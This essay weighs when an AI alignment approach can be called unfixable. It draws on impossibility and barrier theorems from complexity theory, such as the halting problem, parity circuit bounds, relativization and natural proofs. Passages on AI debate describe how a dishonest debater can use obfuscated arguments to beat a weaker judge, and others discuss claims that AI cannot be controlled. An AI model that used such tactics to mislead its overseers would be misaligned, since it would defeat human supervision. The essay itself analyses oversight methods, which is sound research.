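# What evidence can justify claiming an alignment approach cannot be made to work

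## What it means to say that an approach cannot be fixed

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Researchers have proposed many techniques, such as training a system on human judgments of its behavior, having one AI system check another, and limiting how much a system may change its surroundings. All of these have known failures, and several have no known complete fix. Some researchers conclude that a given technique cannot work and that effort should go elsewhere, while others think the same failures are normal in early work on a hard problem.

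This disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the word "cannot," which people use for claims of very different strength. Mathematicians and computer scientists have long experience with claims of impossibility and a precise vocabulary for them. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems also settled many old open questions in these fields, so we can now compare what people believed impossible with the answers.

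Two alignment techniques make good test cases because people have said that each cannot work. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge, usually a human, decides. As Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the hope is that each debater will focus on the flaws in the other's argument until the dispute comes down to a point simple enough for the judge. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the general name for ways people might supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves.

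An impact measure is a penalty on how much an AI system changes the world, meant to prevent disasters without a full statement of human values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes two of them. Relative reachability penalizes actions that reduce the system's ability to reach other states of the world, such as a robot breaking a vase that it cannot put back together. Attainable utility preservation penalizes actions that change how well the system could pursue a set of other goals, compared with a default such as doing nothing.

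### Unfixed and unfixable

An approach is *unfixed* when every version tried so far has failed, and *unfixable* when no member of a stated family of techniques can meet a stated standard under stated conditions. The family consists of every version and repair the claim covers, including repairs nobody has thought of yet.

Showing that one method fails is much easier than showing that no method will work, as a joke from complexity theory (the study of how much time or memory a computation needs) illustrates. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026) describes an imaginary boss at Meta who asks for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2026) repeats an "algorithm" from Bill Gasarch for this kind of task. It records who is friends with whom in a table, computes the table's eigenvalues (a list of numbers derived from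 the table), and reports that the group exists if there are two primes p and q such that the pth and qth eigenvalues differ by more than 1/300. The algorithm is nonsense, and a single network on which it gives the wrong answer would refute it. But someone who wants to show that *no* fast method exists must rule out this one and infinitely many others, most of which nobody will ever write down.

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, making the same point about alignment. People had repeatedly declared friendly AI impossible because a powerful enough system would rewrite its own code and escape any constraint. Yudkowsky replied that such a claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, as did the old claims that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine or fly to the Moon,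 so a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

In *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguishes two meanings of "impossible": "Mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" and "I can't see any way to do that." He says he has only ever used the word in the second sense. The essay's example of the first is a perpetual motion machine. People understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them obeying known physics will run forever. In a field that nobody understands well, a person looking for a solution will fail to find one whether or not it exists, and a few more years of work may lead to a different result.

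Yampolskiy quotes this distinction and then tries to show that controlling advanced AI is impossible in the provable sense. But readers can forget that even a proof holds only "conditional on specified axioms." If an axiom does not fit the real system, the conclusion may not fit it either.

### Some terms from complexity theory

An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that a computer can follow. For example, a computer can find the largest number in a list by reading through the list and keeping track of the largest number so far. Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. It runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Checking a list of 100 names for duplicates by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons. Going through every possible selection from those 100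 names takes about 10³⁰ steps, which is too many for any computer to finish in practice.

The *worst case* is the hardest input of a given size, as opposed to the inputs people meet in practice. Someone looking for a name in an unsorted list of 100 names will check about 50 of them on average, and all 100 in the worst case.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, even in the worst case. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with a Sudoku puzzle, which may take an hour to fill in and seconds to check. Similarly, a computer can check a proposed group of 300 friends by looking up 44,850 pairs of people, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying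 all the groups. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question, though most computer scientists believe they differ.

An *upper bound* is a method that solves a problem within a certain amount of time, memory or other resource, which shows that this amount is enough. A *lower bound* is a proof that every method of a given kind needs at least a certain amount. For example, going through a list of n numbers and comparing each one with the largest so far finds the largest in n − 1 comparisons, which is an upper bound. The lower bound is also n − 1, because every number except the largest must lose at least one comparison before a method can rule it out, and each comparison has only one loser. This proof applies even to methods nobody has invented, because it doesn't depend on how a method chooses its comparisons. However, it covers only methods that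 learn about the numbers by comparing them two at a time.

For harder problems the two bounds can stay apart for decades. The usual way of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a way that takes about n^2.81. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says that OpenAI brought the exponent down to 9/4 in October 2026 and published a proof on November 24 that no method has a smaller one.

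### The four parts of a claim

The list example works because it is explicit about what it covers. Anyone who calls an alignment approach unfixable likewise has to state the family of techniques, the standard of success, the conditions, and the resources allowed.

It is often hard to say which variants belong to a family of approaches. In the original form of debate, one debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and the opponent tries to point to a false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) changes the opponent's role so that it only assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, and the first debater chooses which of them to argue about next. A critic who claims that debate cannot be fixed must show that this version fails too, unless they don't count it as debate, in which case their claim is narrower and this repair cannot refute it. Either choice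 is legitimate if the critic makes it before anyone proposes the repair.

The standard an approach must meet may be a perfect guarantee, a high probability of success, or an improvement on doing nothing. Yampolskiy uses the strictest, concluding that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100% safe, and that anything less is insufficient where human survival is at stake. A reader may accept the first claim but reject the second. Disputes over impact measures are often about the standard too. Critics object that a penalty cannot do a particular job, and *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* gives the defenders' reply that nobody intended it for that job or as a complete solution. Even if no impact measure can be free of human values, safe and useful all at once, one might still have two of these properties.

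The main choices of conditions are the worst case, the typical case, and inputs picked by an adversary to make the method fail. Yampolskiy again chooses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to the hardest version would also handle the easier ones. He grants that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. But a proof that nobody can control the hardest system leaves open whether the systems between it and the tic-tac-toe program can be controlled. Fortnow makes the same distinction about P and NP, which could differ while existing software works fine on the problems people care about. This is less reassuring when there is an adversary, who will look for the worst case.

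Headlines also tend to omit the conditions on a claim. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment, which is a serious claim but much weaker than the title.

Resource requirements can reverse what a result means in practice. These resources include computing time, the strength of the AI systems involved, and the number of human judgments a method uses. For example, Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use.

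### Four readings of "debate cannot work"

The sentence "debate cannot work" leaves all four parts blank. Here are some ways to fill them in.

| Claim | Family | Standard | Conditions | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original form of debate lets a liar win | One protocol | The honest debater wins | A dishonest opponent | Debaters of equal, limited computing power |
| Fragile arguments cost many human judgments | Every protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions | A fair chance of finding the flaw | A dishonest debater | The number of questions put to people |
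| No protocol is always right | Every protocol | Perfection | Worst case | Unlimited |
| No protocol helps a weak judge at all | Every protocol | Better than the judge alone | Typical case | Whatever is practical |

The original form of debate lets a liar win, because a dishonest debater can produce what researchers call an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw the opponent cannot find with the computing power available. This shows that one version of debate fails, but it doesn't show that every version does. The failure also depends on how much computing power the debaters have. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, had a protocol that works for debaters with unlimited computing power.

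Li and colleagues proved the claim about fragile arguments as a theorem, and it is a good example of how to state a limit. They use a number ρ to measure how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts. If a conclusion needs only a majority of its sub-claims to be true, and two thirds of them are, ρ is about 4. If it needs all of 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 99. When an argument has d layers of sub-claims, each with sensitivity ρ, every protocol in the family needs on the order of ρ^d human judgments. With three layers, ρ^d is about 64 in the first case and 970,299 in the second. The paper also contains a protocol that needs only about ρ^d judgments, so debate can succeed up to the limit.

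Human judges make mistakes, so it is hard to deny that every protocol is sometimes wrong. Because this applies to all of them, it is not an objection to debate in particular.

Only the claim that debate never helps a weak judge would by itself justify dropping the whole approach, and one protocol that helps such a judge would refute it. Li and colleagues cite experiments that give some evidence of such help, in which certain limited language models judged other models' output more accurately with debate. Sweeping verdicts still appear in print. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), for example, lists debate among the approaches that its corollaries are supposed to eliminate. Its one-line entry on debate says that complex reasoning requires universal approximation, the ability to imitate any function, and that universal approximation is catastrophic. The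 entry doesn't specify a protocol, a judge or a budget.

### Kinds of evidence, and the price of a mistake

People who say that something cannot work usually offer one of the following in support:

- an unconditional result, which is a theorem that relies on no unproved conjecture, such as the lower bound of n − 1 comparisons;
- a barrier theorem, a proof that a whole class of proof methods or algorithms cannot settle a given question or pass a given limit, or in the formula of Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, "Technique X will not suffice to prove Y";
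- a conditional result, of the form "if this conjecture holds, then that is impossible," such as the theorem that if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the largest group of mutual friends in a network;
- the conviction of experts;
- a long run of failures.

How much evidence to require before calling an approach unfixable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who wrongly declares an approach unfixable gives up something that would have worked, and may never find out. Yudkowsky describes a loop in which people do not try what seems impossible, and so do not gain the understanding that would make it seem less impossible.

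The opposite mistake is to spend years on something hopeless. "The chips are the years of your life," Yudkowsky writes of such work, and adds that knowing when to lose hope is an important skill. Yampolskiy complains that alignment researchers invested in the problem without first showing that it is not in an unsolvable class, a standard precaution in computer science. The mistake can also harm other people. Großmann warns that waiting for a solution that may never come delays protective measures that society already needs. A company that trusts a hopeless safeguard may also release a system it would otherwise have held back.

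The consequences of being wrong depend on the decision. A researcher choosing next year's project can reasonably act on a hunch, since others will go on trying the approach. A funder about to end all work on it needs much better evidence, because afterwards nobody will be looking for a way to make it work.

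## Proofs that rule out every method at once

An unconditional result is the best evidence that something cannot work. Its proof usually has to exclude infinitely many candidates in finitely many lines, so it has to use something they all share. Quanta Magazine's *When Math Gets Impossibly Hard* (2020) gives the example of a cyclist in Pittsburgh who wants to leave home, cross each of 22 river bridges exactly once, and return. There are about 10²¹ orders in which to cross the bridges. But three of the bridges lead to Herrs Island, and any round trip must cross those three an even number of times in total, because each visit to the island takes one crossing in and one out. Crossing each of them once would make three crossings, so every order can be ruled out without trying any of them.

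### Invariants: trisecting an angle

Ancient Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with an unmarked ruler and a compass. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel published a proof that no such method exists. A single angle that no construction can trisect is enough to prove this, and 60° is one.

The proof first translates geometry into algebra. Suppose a drawing begins with a segment of length 1, and new points appear only where lines and circles cross. Finding where two lines cross takes addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Finding where a circle crosses a line or another circle may also take a square root. So every constructible length can be computed from 1 using these five operations.

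The next step is to find an *invariant*, a property that every permitted move preserves. At the start, the available numbers are the fractions. If a construction produces √2, arithmetic gives all numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. These numbers form a *field*, a set closed under the four arithmetic operations. Its *degree* is 2 because it takes two fractions to specify each number in it. Adding √3 gives the numbers a + b√2 + c√3 + d√6, and the degree rises to 4. Each new square root either doubles the degree or leaves it unchanged, so the degree stays a power of 2 however long the construction gets.

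A single number also has a degree, which is the lowest degree of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients that it solves. For example, √2 has degree 2 because it solves x² − 2 = 0 and none of lower degree. By a standard theorem of algebra, the degree of a number divides the degree of any field of this kind that contains it. The degree of a constructible length must therefore be a power of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).

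Anyone who could trisect a 60° angle could construct a length of cos 20°. The formula cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, with θ = 20° and cos 60° = 1/2, shows that x = cos 20° solves 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. If x also solved an equation of lower degree with rational coefficients, this cubic would factor and have a fraction as a root. The only candidates are ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and ±1/8, and none of them works. So cos 20° has degree 3, which does not divide any power of 2.

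The proof works because the rules define exactly which moves are allowed, and a small change to the rules makes trisection possible. Archimedes trisected an angle using a ruler with two marks one unit apart. Draw a circle of radius 1 around the corner B of the angle, crossing one side at A, and extend the other side backward past B. Keep the ruler's edge on A and slide it until one mark, C, lies on the circle and the other mark, D, lies on the extended line. The ruler now makes an angle b with the line at D. The lengths AB, BC and CD are all 1, so the triangles BCD and ABC each have two equal sides. The angle at A is therefore 2b, and the original angle is 2b + b = 3b.

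The theorem also rules out only exact trisection. Repeated halving with an unmarked ruler and a compass can produce 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on of an angle, and these fractions add up to 1/3. The first five give a third of 60° to within 0.02°, which is accurate enough for carpentry.

People believed the theorem long before they could prove it. Lützen (2009), in *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, found that most mathematicians since Pappus, in late antiquity, had thought trisection impossible, but nobody before René Descartes suggested that this was something to prove. Gasarch's blog post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) repeats a similar point from David Richeson's history of the problem, that people "knew" the answer without having a proof or any notion of what an impossibility proof would be.

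Some early attempts at a proof were flawed. In 1754 Jean Étienne Montucla argued that lines and circles cannot solve a cubic equation, because it has three roots and they meet in at most two points. This overlooks constructions with several steps, which can solve some equations with four roots. Lützen also cites an 1838 dictionary that declared trisection, doubling the cube and squaring the circle all impossible. The dictionary was correct, but nobody proved that squaring the circle was impossible until 1882.

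### Diagonalization: the halting problem

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no tool can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose someone proposes a checker, H. We can use it to write a new program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "stops," and stops if H outputs "runs forever." If we run D on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong. If H never produces an output, it has also failed.

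The name *diagonalization* comes from a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, where each entry records whether the row's program stops when given the column's text. D differs from the first program in the first column, from the second program in the second column, and so on down the diagonal, so D has no row in the table. If H worked, D would be a program and would have a row, so H cannot work.

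This argument shows how to defeat any checker, including those nobody has written yet. It needed an exact definition of "program," which Turing supplied by describing a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. Because such a table can be written as finite text, one program can take another as input, and any checker that is a program can become part of D.

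The halting theorem shows that every checker gets some program wrong, but no single program is one that every checker gets wrong. Any program either stops or runs forever, so either a useless checker that always answers "stops" or one that always answers "runs forever" will judge it correctly. The theorem therefore allows tools that are right about most of the programs people write, or that sometimes answer "don't know." It also allows a tool that reports whether a program stops within a million steps, since the tool can run the program for that long. Gasarch, in *Review of Proven Impossible*, notes that some people outside mathematics find the theorem defeatist, but that knowing what you can't do is useful because you can modify your goals. A generalization called Rice's theorem covers many other questions about what programs do, and comes up later in arguments about alignment.

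### Counting: most functions need huge circuits

For each checker, the halting proof constructs a specific program that defeats it. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that a proof can work without constructing a specific example. He studied *Boolean functions*, which take n bits (zeros and ones) and return one bit, and *circuits*, which compute these functions by combining bits in simple components called gates.

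A function of 20 bits has 2²⁰ possible inputs, or 1,048,576, and can return 0 or 1 on each, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. In a circuit with up to 30,000 two-input gates, each gate is one of 16 kinds, and each of its inputs comes from one of at most 30,020 places (the original bits and the other gates). There are therefore at most (16 × 30,020²)^30,000 such circuits, which is less than 2^1,013,000. Each circuit computes only one function, so fewer than one function in 2^35,000 has a circuit this small.

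The same calculation for n bits shows that most functions need on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, or around 10²⁸ for 100 bits. The proof doesn't depend on how a circuit works, so it applies to every design, however clever. It requires only a definition of circuits precise enough to count them.

It also doesn't identify a single hard function, just as we can be certain that two people in a group of 367 share a birthday without knowing which two. Most Boolean functions are patternless lists of zeros and ones that nobody would want to compute, and the functions people care about could all belong to the tiny minority that are easy. An argument that most possible AI designs are unsafe would have the same weakness, because engineers do not pick designs at random.

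Proving that a particular function is hard takes more than counting. VP ≠ VNP is a major result of this kind for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved it only in November 2026, according to Computational Complexity.

### Simplification: parity and shallow circuits

Complexity theorists managed this in the 1980s for a weaker kind of circuit and a very simple function, *parity*. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The circuits have a fixed number of layers, called their *depth*, however long the input is. They use NOT gates, which flip a bit, and AND and OR gates, which take any number of inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

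The proof for two layers is short. Suppose a layer of AND gates feeds into one OR gate. If an AND gate doesn't take one of the bits as input, flipping that bit changes the parity but not the gate's output, so the gate sometimes makes the circuit output 1 when it should output 0. Every useful AND gate must therefore take all n bits as input, so it outputs 1 for exactly one string. Half of the 2ⁿ strings have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits.

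A third layer allows a much smaller circuit. It can split the 100 bits into ten groups of ten, compute the parity of each group, and then compute the parity of the ten results. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) gives a general size for circuits built this way. For three layers, the size is n × 2^√n, or about 100,000 for 100 bits.

*Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) recounts how researchers found the limit on circuits that compute parity. In the early 1980s Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved that no circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute it. In 1986 Håstad proved that, for large enough n, circuits with d layers need size at least exp(c·n^(1/(d−1))) to compute the parity of n bits, where c is a positive number that depends only on d. Apart from the constant in the exponent, this bound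 matches the size of the best known circuits.

The proof relies on a *random restriction*, which fixes most of the input bits at random and leaves the rest free. According to *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015), the method goes back to Subbotovskaya in 1961. Fixing bits makes a shallow circuit much simpler. For example, an AND gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0, which makes its output 0 whatever the free bits are. Parity doesn't get simpler in this way, because what remains is the parity of the free bits or its opposite.

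Håstad's *switching lemma* measures how much simpler the circuit becomes. Suppose we have an OR of AND gates of at most w bits each, and we leave a fraction σ of the bits free (σ < 1/5) and fix the rest at random. We can then usually work out its value by reading at most t of the free bits, one after another. The chance that this fails is at most (10σw)^t. With w = 10, σ = 1/200 and t = 20, that is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If a circuit contains fewer than a million such pieces, the expected number of failures is less than one, so at least one way of fixing the bits simplifies all of them together.

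A piece that depends on so few bits at a time can be written as either an OR of small ANDs or an AND of small ORs. The proof uses the form that matches the next layer, so the two layers merge. *Separating Circuits* (2021) describes each restriction as removing one layer. After d − 2 rounds, only two layers are left, and their gates read fewer bits than are still free. The two-layer argument shows that such a circuit cannot compute parity. The original circuit can therefore compute parity only if it has so many pieces that some always fail to simplify, which is why the bound is exponential.

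The theorem covers every circuit of the stated shape, including any that nobody could ever find. But it applies only if the depth stays fixed as the input grows. If the number of layers can grow slowly with n, parity is easy to compute. For example, 99 small circuits that each compute the parity of two bits can be arranged in a seven-level tree to compute the parity of 100 bits.

### How far to trust the theorem

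Proofs like these can contain mistakes. Lützen describes a gap in Wantzel's proof, where one step fails for equations with repeated roots. Julius Petersen published a complete version in 1877, but apparently nobody pointed out the gap until Robin Hartshorne did around 2000. People can also check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through an early manuscript of the switching lemma as a student until he felt he had checked every step, yet having no intuition for the proof when his advisor asked for it.

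A proof can be written in a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This largely removes the worry about hidden gaps. Wesonga's proof of the parity bound is in Lean, and AI coding agents wrote much of it under Wesonga's direction. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because Lean would reject a faulty step.

Lean, though, checks the theorem as someone has coded it. Gasarch argues that the issue is the chance that the code states a different theorem from the one intended, not bugs in Lean. For example, "for every construction there is an angle that it fails to trisect" sounds much like Wantzel's theorem but is weaker, because Wantzel's proof gives one angle that no construction can trisect. Both statements are true, so Lean would accept a correct proof of either.

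Software that translates mathematics into Lean makes such errors. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, built a test set of 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements, some of which did not match. Checking only that the formal statement was well formed caught 41.2% of the mismatches, and asking a language model to judge caught 63.3%. Their method, which compares what follows from each statement, caught 89.6% and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful translations.

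A written proof can also differ from its Lean version even when the theorem is the same. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked for a Lean translation. The chatbot returned a correct proof instead. They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean version needs five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they caution people who rely on the written argument or borrow a step from it.

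Someone who wants to use an impossibility theorem therefore needs to read its statement and definitions closely, even if they skip the proof. In Wesonga's code, a circuit with three layers has a depth of 4, because the code also counts the wire to the output. Another Lean library counts depth differently and ignores NOT gates. The constants matter too. For three layers, Wesonga's formula guarantees a size of at least 2 only once the input reaches about 33 million bits, so it rules out nothing for an input of 100 bits. The formula still grows exponentially after that threshold, and Wesonga did not try to find the best constants.

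## Theorems about what a method of attack cannot achieve

Nobody has settled whether P equals NP, but since the 1970s complexity theorists have proved that several ways of attacking the question cannot succeed. These barrier theorems are the closest formal model for the claim that an alignment approach cannot work, because they rule out a method and leave open whether another could reach the goal. Gasarch distinguishes them from the informal remarks in many papers that their methods don't extend any further.

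### Relativization

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that can tell, in a single step, whether any given bit string belongs to a fixed set. A proof *relativizes* if it remains valid when every program in it can query the same oracle. Turing's halting proof relativizes because if the checker H queries the oracle, the program D that uses H can make the same query, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Most arguments that involve running programs without examining how they work also relativize.

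In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different.

The oracle that makes P and NP equal can solve any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose a program with this oracle can check proposed solutions to some problem in polynomial time. An ordinary computer could find out whether a solution exists by checking every candidate in turn, reusing the same memory and working out the oracle's answers itself. This needs only a polynomial amount of memory, so the problem is in PSPACE and the oracle can solve it in one step. With this oracle, finding a solution is therefore about as easy as checking one.

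The other oracle holds a secret list of strings, and the problem is to say whether the list contains any string of length n. Checking a proposed string takes one question. To make finding one hard, Baker, Gill and Solovay build the list in stages, one for each polynomial-time program. They pick a length n that no earlier stage has touched, run the program, and answer "no" to every question about strings of that length. If n is 100 and the program takes n³ steps, it can ask about at most a million of the roughly 10³⁰ strings. If its answer is that the list has no string of length 100, they add one it didn't ask about, and otherwise they add nothing. The program is wrong either way, so no polynomial-time program solves the problem.

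A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P and NP differ in the presence of the PSPACE oracle, which is false. A relativizing proof that P = NP would also prove that they are equal in the presence of the secret strings, which is false too. A proof of either answer must therefore contain a step that fails when an oracle is present.

Gasarch first described this as a limit on "recursion-theoretic techniques" and changed the phrase to "relativizing techniques" on ChatGPT's advice. The new wording is better because recursion theory has no clear boundary, but anyone can check a proof line by line to see whether it relativizes.

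### Getting past oracles, and algebrization

The best-known proof that gets past this barrier concerns *interactive proofs*. In these, a verifier with polynomial time and a source of random numbers questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. IP is the class of problems for which an honest prover can convince the verifier of the right answer, while a dishonest one has almost no chance of convincing it of a wrong one.

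In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle with which some statements of the form "this NP problem has no solution" have no interactive proof. Two years later Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that without an oracle all such statements have interactive proofs. Adi Shamir soon extended their method to every problem in PSPACE, which gives IP = PSPACE.

The method replaces "x AND y" with xy and "NOT x" with 1 − x, which turns a logical formula into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up the polynomial's values over all 2ⁿ inputs gives the number of solutions.

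Suppose the prover claims that the total is 0. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, with the other variables already summed over. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, then picks a random number, such as 7, and sets the first variable to it. The prover must then justify the polynomial's value at 7 in the same way, using the next variable. After n rounds every variable has a value, and the verifier can evaluate the original polynomial itself.

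A prover who lied about the total must send a wrong polynomial at the start. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the wrong polynomial will almost certainly differ from the right one at a random point. The prover is then either caught or has to defend another false claim. With 100 variables, degree 300 and random numbers from a range of about 10¹², the prover escapes detection with a probability of at most 3 in 100 million.

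The step that sets a variable to 7 fails with an oracle. The oracle answers questions only about strings of zeros and ones, so a formula that contains such questions has no value when a variable is 7.

In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson asked what happens if the oracle does supply these extra values, through a low-degree polynomial that matches its ordinary answers on zeros and ones. They called an argument *algebrizing* if it still works in this setting. (Strictly, their definition gives the extended oracle to only one of the two classes being compared.) The proof of IP = PSPACE algebrizes. But they also showed that no algebrizing argument can settle P versus NP in either direction, so turning logic into arithmetic is not enough on its own.

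### Natural proofs

Another way to prove P ≠ NP would be to show that some NP problem needs circuits larger than polynomial size, since any polynomial-time program can be rewritten as circuits of polynomial size. After the theorem about parity and shallow circuits, researchers hoped to extend the same style of argument to stronger circuits. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why these attempts had stalled.

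They noticed that the known proofs follow a common plan. Each identifies a property of Boolean functions, then shows that the target function has it and no function with small circuits does. For parity, the property can be that the function never becomes constant when we fix all but k of its input bits. Parity has this property, but functions with small shallow circuits lack it for suitable k when there are many input bits, as the random restrictions in Håstad's proof show.

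Razborov and Rudich called a proof of this kind *natural* if its property meets two further conditions:

- The property is *constructive* if a computer with the function's full table of values can test for it in time polynomial in the length of the table, which is 2ⁿ.
- The property is *large* if a randomly chosen function has it with a reasonable probability, at least one over some polynomial in 2ⁿ.

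The parity property meets both conditions. For functions of 20 bits with k = 6 left free, there are about 635 million ways to choose and fix the other 14, and a computer can check them all. A random function is constant on the remaining 64 inputs with probability 1/2⁶³, so fewer than one function in ten billion becomes constant under at least one of these choices.

A natural proof against general circuits would give us a way to break codes. A *pseudorandom function* is one that a small circuit can compute with a secret key, but that nobody without the key can tell apart from a random function in a reasonable time. Given a mystery function, we could write out its table and test for the property the proof uses. A random function often has this property, but a pseudorandom function never does because it has small circuits, so the test would tell them apart.

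This counts as breaking the function even though writing out the table takes exponential time, because the key can be much longer than the input. Suppose breaking an m-bit key takes about 2^√m steps, and functions with n-bit inputs have n³-bit keys. For 20-bit inputs, the key has 8,000 bits and breaking it should take about 2⁸⁹ steps. A test that takes the cube of the table's length needs only 2⁶⁰, and the gap widens as n grows. The function still has polynomial-size circuits, because n³ is a polynomial. So if pseudorandom functions of this strength exist, no natural proof can show that a problem needs more than polynomial-size circuits.

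This barrier is a conditional result. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP, because if P equaled NP a computer could find the key quickly. The barrier to proving P ≠ NP therefore rests on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. Razborov and Rudich proved one version without the assumption. They showed that no natural proof can establish that computing discrete logarithms, a problem used in cryptography, takes exponential-size circuits, because the proof would supply a faster way of computing them.

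The definition also suggests where to look for other proofs. Shannon's counting argument uses the property of having no small circuit, which is large, but nobody knows how to test for it quickly. Diagonalization avoids largeness by constructing one particular function that disagrees with every small circuit, so the proof doesn't need a property that random functions share.

### Lower bounds that start from an algorithm

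Ryan Williams used diagonalization in this way in 2010. His theorem concerns *ACC0* circuits, which are shallow circuits like those in the parity theorem, but with added gates that count ones modulo a fixed number, such as 6. Until then, nobody could rule out that polynomial-size circuits of this kind solve every problem in *NEXP*, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

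Williams began with an algorithm that determines whether any of the 2ⁿ possible inputs to an n-input ACC0 circuit makes it output 1, somewhat faster than trying them all. If small ACC0 circuits could solve everything in NEXP, then by earlier work the exponentially long solutions to these problems would have short descriptions, in the form of small circuits that output them one bit at a time. Williams's algorithm could check such a description faster than a computer could write out the solution. Every problem with solutions checkable in about 2ⁿ steps would then have solutions checkable in noticeably fewer, which contradicts a theorem that others had proved by diagonalization.

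The algorithm analyzes the circuit gate by gate, so the argument doesn't relativize. The argument derives its contradiction from diagonalization and uses no property of random functions, so the natural proofs barrier doesn't apply.

In 2004 Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo proved that a fast deterministic way to tell whether an algebraic circuit always computes zero would imply new circuit lower bounds. Finding such an algorithm would therefore also prove the bounds. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had instead taken the result as a reason for pessimism, concluding that the algorithm was out of reach because they didn't know how to prove the bounds. The paper points to a 2026 algorithm from OpenAI and Anthropic that already implies a lower bound no earlier technique could prove.

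### VP and VNP

The largest advance of this kind is the November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the *determinant* is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the *permanent* is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. In general, each way of choosing one entry from each row and column gives a product of the chosen entries. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts the others, while the permanent adds them all.

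A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs make it possible to calculate the determinant without computing every product, using a method taught in school that takes about 2,700 multiplications. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the permanent, and the best known methods take about 2ⁿ steps for an n-by-n table.

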